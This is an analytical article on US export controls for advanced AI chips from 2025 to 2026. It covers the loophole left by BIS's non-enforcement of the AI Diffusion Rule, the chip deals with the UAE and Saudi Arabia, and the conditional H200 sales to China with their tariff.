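Suppose a server maker wanted to sell machines with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to an Alibaba subsidiary in Malaysia. In 2024 it would have needed a license because Alibaba is headquartered in China. In June 2025 the only remaining license requirement for the sale was in a paragraph that BIS had apparently said it would not enforce. The same uncertainty applied in Singapore and most of the rest of the world, except for the 45 or so countries under chip controls since 2023, where BIS was understood to be enforcing the requirement for all customers.

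The issue became public a year later. "The floodgates have quietly opened", an unsigned memo dated May 29, 2026, that circulated in Washington, argued that Chinese companies now faced effectively no restrictions on buying the best AI chips. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In it, BIS wrote "The answer is yes" in response to exporters who had recently asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement.

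BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy had never covered it. In Hawkins's Bloomberg article *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, an unnamed BIS official said that any company that had shipped to Chinese firms without a license had broken the law. Other Trump officials disagreed, and at least some of them believed that BIS's decisions in May 2025 had made such shipments legal until that Sunday.

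The press release supports both readings. In it, BIS complained about "new requirements", a phrase that would not cover the older one. But Kessler's instruction not to enforce "the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule" made no exception for anything the rule had carried over. In the 2026 guidance, BIS described its policy more narrowly than Kessler had, as covering only the rule's "new compliance requirements".

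BIS has the better argument about what the administration intended. On the day it suspended the rule, it published a warning about the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and it is hard to believe that the same officials meant to let Alibaba buy Blackwells in Malaysia. The officials who thought the sales legal overstated their case, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. At most, BIS had promised not to punish exporters for the sales. But exporters had to plan around what BIS had published, and for a year it published nothing that settled whether the sales were legal.

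The memo also made a more serious allegation, without giving evidence, that in spring 2026 BIS had told one company in a written advisory opinion that it needed no license to ship to Chinese customers in most countries. The BIS official called this false. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written form, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

### Evidence of purchases

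No public source identifies a buyer, a seller or a shipment that went through the gap. The largest estimate comes from one unnamed person in the chip industry, who told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that exports to Chinese subsidiaries during the year were in the hundreds of thousands of chips. Even 200,000 would be four times the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for a typical Tier 2 country. That cap is usually given in H100s, which are less powerful than Blackwell chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale", but gave no figures.

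In the guidance, BIS told "bona fide" data center operators that they could keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the think tank FDD, treats this as a sign that American firms had illicitly sold chips to Chinese ones. The inference is plausible but weak. BIS could have added this permission only because it did not know what had been shipped and wanted to avoid shutting down data centers while it found out.

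Some evidence also suggests that the industry avoided using the gap. Nvidia could not have used it for its own shipments, because BIS had separately required the company, by letter, to obtain licenses. Some firms kept applying for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. Nvidia's spokesperson said its partners had consistently acted as though no loophole existed. But Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, and the BIS letter did not bind the companies that build its chips into servers, which is how customers usually buy the chips. Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any sales had taken place.

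BIS's stated policy therefore had a gap, but the gap's effect on China's supply of chips is unknown. The lack of documented sales is only weak evidence that none took place, because a company that believed it needed no license would not have applied for one, and the sale would not appear in BIS's licensing files.

The guidance treated buyers and sellers differently. A data center that had received unlicensed chips could keep running them, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* noted, but only as long as BIS allowed it. BIS gave sellers no such assurance and referred them to its procedure for disclosing their own violations. Exporters were also unsure whether the guidance covered products that contain advanced AI chips but have their own entries on the control list, so BIS issued a further clarification on June 17. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about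 Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covered these products.

McGuire and others saw a second gap that the guidance did not close, in BIS's separate rule on foundries, which are companies such as TSMC that make chips for other companies. Under that rule, a foundry must presume that certain advanced chips fall under entry 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise. The presumption matters only if chips in that category need a license. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, said that BIS had arguably nullified the foundry rule, without repealing it, by suspending the worldwide license requirement. If so, TSMC could have made advanced chips for a Chinese firm such as Tencent. The BIS official denied this too. Both disputes were about how leaving one rule unenforced affected another rule that depended on it, and BIS could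 have avoided them by properly repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. Hawkins found that BIS had twice drafted rules that would have settled both questions.

### The repeal of November 19, 2026

BIS repealed the rule in the same document that created new controls on remote access and on five countries. Its November 15 press release about the document did not mention the repeal.

The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement, and with it the country caps. It also removed several license exceptions and entry 4E091, the control on model weights. The government had never enforced that control, so American developers could send unpublished weights abroad much as before, but doing so no longer violated a regulation. BIS restored the pre-2025 license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and it described the requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies as already existing.

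The Trump administration rejected the tiers in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two other parts of the rule. The first is the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which remains useful because many of the places where companies assemble and test chips, now including Malaysia, are still subject to a license requirement. The second is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. This makes new tiers easy to create, because BIS can add a country to the license requirement without first extending its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips on their way there.

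Combining the repeal with new controls in one rule also made both harder to challenge in Congress, because a disapproval resolution applies to a whole rule. Members who wanted the 2025 system back would have had to vote down the new restrictions on China as well, and those who disliked the restrictions would have risked reviving the worldwide license requirement.

### What firms risked in the meantime

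In the November rule, BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Six months earlier, it had insisted that it was enforcing a license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies, found in a paragraph whose text came from the AI Diffusion Rule. The two statements are consistent only if, as BIS holds, that requirement was never really part of the AI Diffusion Rule.

An ordinary sale, such as H100s to a Swiss bank, carried little risk. A seller that shipped without a license after May 15, 2025 still violated the text of the regulations, and its only protection was the press release. Repealing a requirement does not automatically excuse earlier violations, so another administration could in theory have pursued these sellers, but it would have had to justify penalizing companies that had relied on the government's own statement.

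A company that sold to a Chinese subsidiary abroad is much more exposed, since BIS regards the sale as a violation. Criminal charges would be hard to prove because they require a willful violation, and the seller could point to a year of silence from BIS and disagreement among the President's officials. A civil penalty is more likely. ECRA gives the company a hearing first, where its best argument would be that BIS had not given fair notice of what it was enforcing. That argument is much stronger for sales before May 31, 2026, than for later ones.

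Exporters that tried to use the rule's benefits could not rely on them. The manufacturing exception stayed in the regulations, but GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy had suspended eligibility for the rule's license exceptions along with its obligations. A chip plant in a country that had needed licenses since 2023 could not be sure that an exception from a rule BIS had said it would not enforce would protect its suppliers, so the cautious course was to apply for a license anyway.

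The repeal settled that question for the future, because BIS kept the exception. But it also opened a new dispute over earlier data center projects that had rented computing power to Chinese companies. BIS included several statements about the legal status of those projects in the November rule, and Morrison Foerster calls the statements "significant but contestable". The projects' operators had relied on BIS's long-standing position that renting out computing power was not an export.

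## Access negotiated deal by deal with Gulf states and other partners

After BIS stopped enforcing the country caps in May 2025, buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) still needed licenses under the 2023 chip controls. But BIS no longer had a published limit on how many chips it could approve for either country, or published requirements for buyers to meet.

Access now took two steps. The governments first announced a partnership, which set out in general terms what each side would build, invest and protect. BIS then had to license sales to particular companies, with conditions attached. The main Gulf buyers waited six months for those licenses, even though there was a presumption of approval for both countries.

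### A campus in Abu Dhabi

On May 15, 2025, Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the campus's planned size as 5 gigawatts, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. G42 was to lead the project with American partners. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) named OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank as partners, and expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

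The official statements included no chip count. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* attributes the best-known figure, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, to unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, estimated from the electricity supply that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200s, according to The National (2025). Neither government had promised that many.

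The White House published one investment condition that sounded firm, a UAE commitment to invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. A joint working group was to start within 30 days, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*.

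The chip shipments took longer. In late July the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, told The National (2025) that officials were still working "to get chips moving". American companies were the first to report progress. Microsoft disclosed in November that it had received licenses in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE. It already had the equivalent of 21,500 there under licenses from the Biden administration.

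On November 19, 2025, 188 days after the unveiling, the US Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The GB300 was then Nvidia's most advanced product.

Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Pietsch (2025) noted in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements on the day Commerce announced the sales. Some of the details may therefore have been unsettled. Outsiders cannot tell whether G42 had to meet a standard like FedRAMP High, how often it reports to BIS, or which customers it must refuse.

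### From licenses to a list of approved companies

On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced much of this licensing for the UAE with a final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule moved the country from Country Group D:4 to A:5, the list of closer partners.

BIS did not give the UAE the general exemption from the chip controls that other A:5 countries had. It kept the license requirement for advanced AI chips and lifted it only for buyers on a new list:

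- **Government agencies of the UAE**, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- **G42 and Core42**, the cloud computing company in G42's group.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

These buyers can receive any number of advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license, but only if everyone who will own or use the chips is on the list. The EAR's separate controls on dangerous uses and users still apply.

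To keep controlling exports to everyone else, BIS had to use the rule it had disowned. The 2023 controls stopped covering the UAE when it left D:4, so the only license requirement left for the most powerful chips was the worldwide one in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS wrote that it would "continue enforcing" that requirement for the UAE. A small Emirati cloud company therefore needed a license in August 2026 under a provision that BIS was not enforcing for a similar company in Switzerland.

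Unlike the American companies' approvals, the approval for G42 and Core42 has a deadline. It expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS wrote that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list. It did not define that phrase, which could mean a new headquarters, new owners or both. As the law firm Steptoe points out, the two companies can receive chips without a license but cannot use Strategic Trade Authorization, a wider exception that the rule opened to the government and the American companies for military items and other sensitive goods.

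Another company can join the list by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS must inform the applicant within five more days. That is faster than any process the 2025 rule offered a company from Tier 2. But the only standard BIS gave for approving commercial buyers, in its discussion of the wider exception, was a case-by-case assessment of American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record.

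Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* described the change as replacing case-by-case approvals with blanket clearance for named partners. This is true for G42, at least until April. BIS still decides case by case for companies that aren't named, and each decision now matters much more because a successful applicant no longer has to apply again for each large order.

### Saudi Arabia

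Saudi Arabia started from almost the same position. Its buyer is Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would buy several hundred thousand of its chips over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. The November license covered nearly twice that first order but only a fraction of the five-year plan.

By August 2026, AMD MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia with Cisco networking equipment and serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The companies' announcement is better evidence of delivery than a license, which only permits a sale. Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that Amazon's cloud project in the kingdom was due to launch within the year.

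In October Humain announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the company's estimate of about 27,000 GPUs, with Blackwell Ultra chips (the kind in a GB300) arriving from late 2026 and the newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that some 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, so more than half of the Saudi capacity may serve an American company. The 27,000 chips would fit within the November 2025 approval if Humain had not already used it, but neither report makes clear whether they count against it.

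Saudi Arabia also promised more investment as the talks went on, raising its commitment from $600 billion in May 2025 to nearly $1 trillion in November. But it remained in D:4 and did not get the status that the UAE received in July 2026. When BIS restored the older license requirements in November 2026, Humain still needed permission for its chips, while G42, for the moment, did not.

### The volumes compared with the 2025 limits

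Comparing these deals with the AI Diffusion Rule requires converting GB300s into H100-equivalents. Nvidia rates a Blackwell Ultra GPU at about 15,000 TFLOPS at 4-bit precision without sparsity. Multiplying by the bit length, 4, gives a TPP of 60,000, or 3.8 H100s. A license for 35,000 of these GPUs comes to 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents.

This conversion overstates the newer chip's advantage for many training runs, because the TPP formula counts the chip's best result, which comes from shorter numbers than those runs use. At 16 bits, a Blackwell Ultra is worth about 2.5 H100s, and the license is worth about 89,000. The table counts each GB300 as one GPU because Commerce called the GB300s "chips", but a GB300 is strictly a module with two GPUs. If Commerce meant modules, the figures for G42 and Humain double.

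| Chips | Basis | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 rule: basic allocation for a country, 2025 to 2027 | Published rule, never enforced | 50,000 |
| 2025 rule: ceiling for one approved company in one country, end of 2026 | Published rule, never enforced | 270,000 |
| Microsoft in the UAE, total by September 2025 | Company disclosure | 26,000 |
| G42, November 2025 | License announced by Commerce | 133,000 |
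| Humain, November 2025 | License announced by Commerce | 133,000 |
| Humain's expansion, October 2026 | Company plan | More than 100,000 |
| UAE imports of 500,000 chips a year | Unnamed sources | 1.1 million a year, if B200s |
| Abu Dhabi campus at full size | Heim's estimate | 5.7 million |
| Listed buyers in the UAE, from July 2026 | Published rule | No limit |

Each Gulf license allowed 2.7 times a country's basic allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule, more than even a doubled allocation. Microsoft's chips would have fit within the basic allocation.

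National validated end user status, which was outside the country cap, is a fairer comparison. G42 and Humain could have applied for it, with ceilings of about 100,000 H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025 and 270,000 a year later. The November licenses were above the first ceiling and well below the second. Even if each GB300 counts as two GPUs, each company's license comes to 266,000 H100-equivalents, just under the second ceiling. The first round of deals therefore gave the Gulf companies computing power somewhat earlier than the Biden rule could have, but not vastly more of it, and the terms were not public.

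The larger break came in July 2026. The Biden rule would have capped G42 at 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and barred an American cloud provider from placing more than 7 percent of its worldwide computing power in the UAE, but neither limit now applies. Under those limits, a campus of 5.7 million H100-equivalents would have needed eighteen Emirati companies at their 2027 ceilings, or American providers with more than 80 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

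### Other partners

Few other governments have an arrangement with published terms that bear on chips. The most general arrangement is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by Executive Order 14320 in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose complete packages for particular countries or regions, including chips, data systems, models and applications, and Commerce selects the ones to support. The selected groups get priority for federal help such as loans and guarantees. The program offers a foreign government financing and some sign of official favor, but no entitlement to chips. The order requires every proposal to comply with export controls, so a group building a data center in Riyadh would still have to apply to BIS for a license.

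The EU's August 2025 trade deal contains a looser exchange. The EU made promises on chip purchases and security, and in return the United States agreed to try to facilitate the exports once the security requirements were in place. Buyers in Germany or Poland needed no license by then, so the US promise mainly offered some protection against future restrictions. It set no volume or deadline and would be very hard to enforce.

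### What the United States gets in return

Investment is the most visible return. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) announces more than $200 billion in commercial deals, on top of an earlier Emirati commitment of $1.4 trillion. These totals deserve some skepticism, because the larger commitment, though spread over ten years, equals roughly two and a half years of the UAE's economic output. The commercial deals can also include purchases Emirati companies would have made anyway.

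The promise to match data centers is more useful, because someone could check it. It also responds to Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, who wrote that the campus could undermine "building the AI future in America". If the UAE keeps the promise, every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will be matched by one in the United States. But the promise is vaguer than the AI Diffusion Rule's 50 percent minimum for American providers, which BIS could have audited. The White House gave no schedule for the matching data centers and no penalty if they aren't built, and the UAE could count projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

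The ability to tailor terms is a better argument for negotiating. BIS in effect told G42 to become an American company within 270 days, which no general rule for 150 countries would have done. The deadline gives BIS leverage over the company's ownership and location that a fixed ceiling would not. BIS can also consider factors that a standard form would miss. It justified the UAE's new status partly by the country's export control system and the presence of a BIS officer there, and partly by military cooperation, including the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the chips as a reward for that help. ECRA allows such rewards, but they can make a country's access depend on events unrelated to the security of its data centers.

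The administration also wants the Gulf to build on American technology, and it has largely succeeded. G42 had already given up Huawei equipment under Biden, and Humain now uses Nvidia, AMD and Cisco. The deals don't fully explain this, since Chinese suppliers had few chips to sell. Their benefit will come more in the future, because software, staff training and later purchases will all be easier if the Gulf companies stay with American suppliers, and a buyer that already has a license has less reason to help Huawei become a serious competitor.

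### Unequal terms

The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, counted the regulatory precedent among the reasons the November approvals mattered to the United States. The approvals are a poor precedent for other governments, because they don't show how to get the same result. Officials in Kazakhstan, for example, can see that two Gulf companies received 35,000 chips each, but not which security measures led to the approvals or how much the investment counted.

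Even the two Gulf states can't easily learn from each other how to get better access. In November 2025, Commerce treated Saudi Arabia and the UAE identically, down to the number of chips. Eight months later, it gave the UAE license-free access for selected buyers and left Saudi Arabia's access unchanged. BIS explained in substantive detail why the UAE deserved the change, but it did not give criteria that Saudi Arabia could try to meet.

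Companies face the same difficulty inside the UAE. The July list includes OpenAI and xAI but not their competitor Anthropic. Anthropic may not have asked, or may have no plans there, but BIS did not explain in the rule how it chose the original eight. A company that applies now at least has a procedure and a deadline.

The 2025 rule also left much to officials' discretion, but it published the conditions for national status, so a company in Tier 2 could begin meeting them before it applied. An Emirati competitor of G42 has only a sentence about interests and track record to guide it.

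### Diversion and rented computing power

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that officials could easily manage the risk of diversion with a security agreement and a policy of "trust but verify", because AI hardware is too bulky to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase (The National, 2025). He was right about the Abu Dhabi campus, where a missing server rack should be easy to notice if somebody inspects the site. The argument is weaker for a dispersed market with many resellers, but the July rule does not create one, since it still requires a license for unlisted buyers.

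The main concern with a company like G42 is remote access to its chips rather than physical theft. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports critics' fear that the UAE's computing power could end up rented to China, which would not require moving any chips. When BIS published the July rule, it had not yet restricted such rentals in general. The rule contains no condition about G42's cloud customers, though the unpublished terms may.

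Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has a commercial interest in that view, but it has some basis, because a company that could lose its access in April has a strong reason to behave well until then.

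The November 2026 rule closed part of the gap. It requires a license for chips if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of only 200 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The requirement is in part 744 of the EAR, which BIS had said the UAE list does not override. G42 can therefore buy chips without a license, but its suppliers need one if they know the chips will serve a large Chinese customer. The rule still depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer can hide its parent company. The public has no way to judge how well G42 checks for this.

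### The sentence about MGX

In the most sharply criticized sentence of the July rule, BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. MGX is not on the list of approved buyers, so it still needs licenses. BIS put the promise in its explanation of the rule, not in the regulations, and gave no reason for singling out the firm.

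MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, a stablecoin from World Liberty Financial that is meant to stay worth one dollar. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, explains that World Liberty is affiliated with the Trump family. A stablecoin's issuer normally invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4 percent interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. Senator Warren condemned the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its national security risks.

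The White House has repeatedly denied that Trump has conflicts of interest, saying that his assets are in a trust that his children manage. But the family still has a financial interest in the businesses, which is what the critics object to. Still, the payment does not prove that MGX bought favorable treatment. The UAE had military and commercial claims on Washington that could explain the whole rule, and the state-backed firm might have benefited from them without the payment.

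BIS could have made the suspicion much easier to assess by naming the standard MGX met and offering the same review to any firm that met it. Because it did not, a rival investor cannot tell whether it lacks a security measure or just connections, and a senator has to ask for testimony to find out.

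## How chip sales to China were blocked, reopened and made conditional

Unlike the Gulf states, China faced a presumption of denial, which the Trump administration kept when it stopped enforcing the country caps. But the administration tightened China's access in April 2025, then loosened it in July and much further the following winter.

### The H20 letter and its reversal

Nvidia built the H20 for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rule brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. It runs at about 148 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 2,370, or 15 percent of the H100's, just low enough to avoid the license requirement. But TPP doesn't account for memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, so the chip was good for running trained models even though it was weak for training them.

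On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS published no rule, and the public learned of the restriction six days later from a filing in which Nvidia warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges for inventory and orders it could no longer use. AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308.

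The reversal was just as informal. On July 14, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would receive licenses for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the next day that the sales were part of a trade agreement under which China would supply rare earth magnets. Nvidia still needed licenses, but officials were now willing to grant them.

In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Trump confirmed it and said he had first asked for 20 percent. In its next filing, Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

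Nvidia cannot have paid much. Chinese regulators summoned the company on July 31 over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and they discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

The episode makes the original security finding hard to assess, because any danger that H20s posed in a Chinese supercomputer in April remained after China agreed to sell magnets. Officials argued that the H20 was an old chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but they could have made both arguments in April.

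On December 8, 2025, a few weeks after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 percent. He excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had lobbied for months for looser controls, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

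### What the January 2026 rule allows

BIS turned the announcement into a regulation on January 15, 2026. Exporters still needed a license, but BIS would now review some applications for China and Macau case by case. It kept the presumption of denial for the rest of Country Group D:5. China, the main target of the chip controls, therefore had better access to the H200 than Cambodia or Nicaragua.

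BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China and Macau, so on paper Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia.

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit partly addresses a weakness that the H20 had exposed in TPP, which doesn't measure memory bandwidth. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900, and Nvidia's B200 is far above it, at about 36,000.

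A product's total shipments to China and Macau, measured by total processing performance (TPP), may not exceed 50 percent of its total shipments to U.S. customers for use in the United States. The U.S. total covers shipments from the product's commercial launch to the date of the application. If U.S. customers had received two million H200s by that date, China and Macau could receive one million.

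Because the count is cumulative, the limit doesn't tighten when American buyers move on to newer chips. If Nvidia stopped selling the H200 in the United States, its total sales to China could still reach half the number it had already sold to American buyers. The limit does rule out another chip like the H20, because a chip made only for China would have no American sales and so its limit would be zero.

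The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. The condition on factory capacity is hard to verify because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related production lines. While Blackwell is in short supply, the capacity used for almost any new H200 could arguably have produced a Blackwell chip instead.

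The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses and describe the buyer's physical security. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or whose parent companies are based in, China or seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. For a large Chinese cloud provider, the list could include most of its customers.

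A buyer that rents out computing power must also agree not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user it has not disclosed, unless BIS gives permission. Alibaba, for example, rents out computing power and publishes many of its models. Read literally, the condition would stop such a company from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS does not discuss published models in the rule.

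These conditions are strict as written, but most apply inside China, where American officials can't inspect a data center without Beijing's cooperation. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" the accuracy of the certifications by any methods it thought appropriate, but it did not explain how it would check a list of remote users supplied by a Chinese company.

**Testing before export.** An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, though it may test a sample of the chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and external connection speed. This is the easiest condition to enforce because the chips are still in the United States. But the risk that a seller has understated a chip's performance is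 fairly small, and the test gives BIS no information about who will use the chip.

BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, including by a letter to one exporter. The exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory. Meeting all the conditions doesn't guarantee a license. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year under the new policy.

### How the government collects its 25 percent

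The government collects the 25 percent through a tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation on January 14, the day before BIS published the January rule. The rule itself does not mention the charge, but it allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan must first enter the country, where the tariff applies, to qualify. If Nvidia applied to ship them directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen, its application would still face a presumption of denial.

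A licensed H200 therefore takes a long route to China:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. The importer brings it into the United States and pays a tariff of 25 percent.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
4. The exporter submits the laboratory's certificate to BIS.
5. The chip leaves for China.

The proclamation applied the tariff to chips in two narrow performance bands, one around the H200 and the other around the MI325X. It exempted chips imported for American data centers and certain other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mostly on chips that enter the United States only to be re-exported.

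The H20 arrangement would have given the government 15 percent of revenue, whereas a tariff is a percentage of the declared import value, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. The tariff has a published legal text, and US Customs and Border Protection routinely collects such charges. Both are clear improvements on the H20 arrangement, which had neither a regulation nor a known method of payment.

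### Whether the payments are legal

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court has enforced this ban strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance for exported goods. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), it unanimously rejected a harbor charge on exports. The government may charge exporters for services, but the charge must fairly match their use of those services. The harbor charge failed this test because it was a percentage of the cargo's value, which had little to do with how much a shipper used the harbor. A 15 percent share of chip revenue would fail even more clearly.

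Section 4815 of ECRA separately bars the government from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. It makes no exception for payments an applicant agrees to make.

The administration never published a full legal defense of the 15 percent. In August 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. Nvidia and AMD's agreement to pay is a weak defense, because officials controlled the licenses and the companies had no other lawful way to make the sales. A better defense is that the constitutional ban covers only exports "from any State," so it may not have applied to H20s made in Asia, which could go to China without entering the United States. The ban in ECRA has no such geographic limit, which made it the stronger objection to the H20 arrangement.

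The tariff answers both objections, at least in form. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this power covered fees on imported oil. The importer owes the tariff whether or not anyone applies for an export license, so the government can argue that the tariff isn't a licensing fee.

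A challenger would reply that the tariff is an export tax collected a few days before the chips leave. BIS requires the chips to enter the country, the proclamation exempts most of those that stay, and Trump had announced the 25 percent as the price of selling to China. It is also hard to see how a tariff on chips that leave again protects the United States from depending on imports. The government also weakened one of its own defenses by routing the chips through the United States, because the H200s, unlike many H20s, leave from an American state. A court might still uphold the tariff, since judges usually defer to the President under section 232. The case against it is serious but less certain than the case against the 15 percent.

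Neither arrangement appears to have been challenged in court. The companies that pay are the obvious plaintiffs, but they wanted the sales. Nvidia warned investors in August 2025 that a demand for a share of its revenue could expose it to litigation. An importer can also pay a tariff and sue for a refund later, so the government can't be sure of keeping the money.

The payment raises a policy problem even if it is legal. Teter's objection to trading away security controls applies more directly here than it did to the Affiliates Rule, because a tariff does not make an H200 in China any safer. The tariff also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. The strongest defense is that officials had already judged the H200 safe enough to sell under the January conditions and then taxed an unusually profitable trade. That defense holds only if the money did not influence the security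 review, and BIS does not publish its reasons for granting individual licenses.

### Licenses without deliveries

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). If all ten bought the maximum, they would receive one million H200s, twenty times the basic allocation that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a Tier 2 country such as Poland or India for three years. One million would be within the 50 percent limit only if American customers had already received at least two million.

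Beijing then became the main obstacle. In mid-July 2026, six months after the rule, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. The first known shipments, to ByteDance and Tencent, arrived in August after China began issuing its own import licenses case by case. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electrical power to run them.

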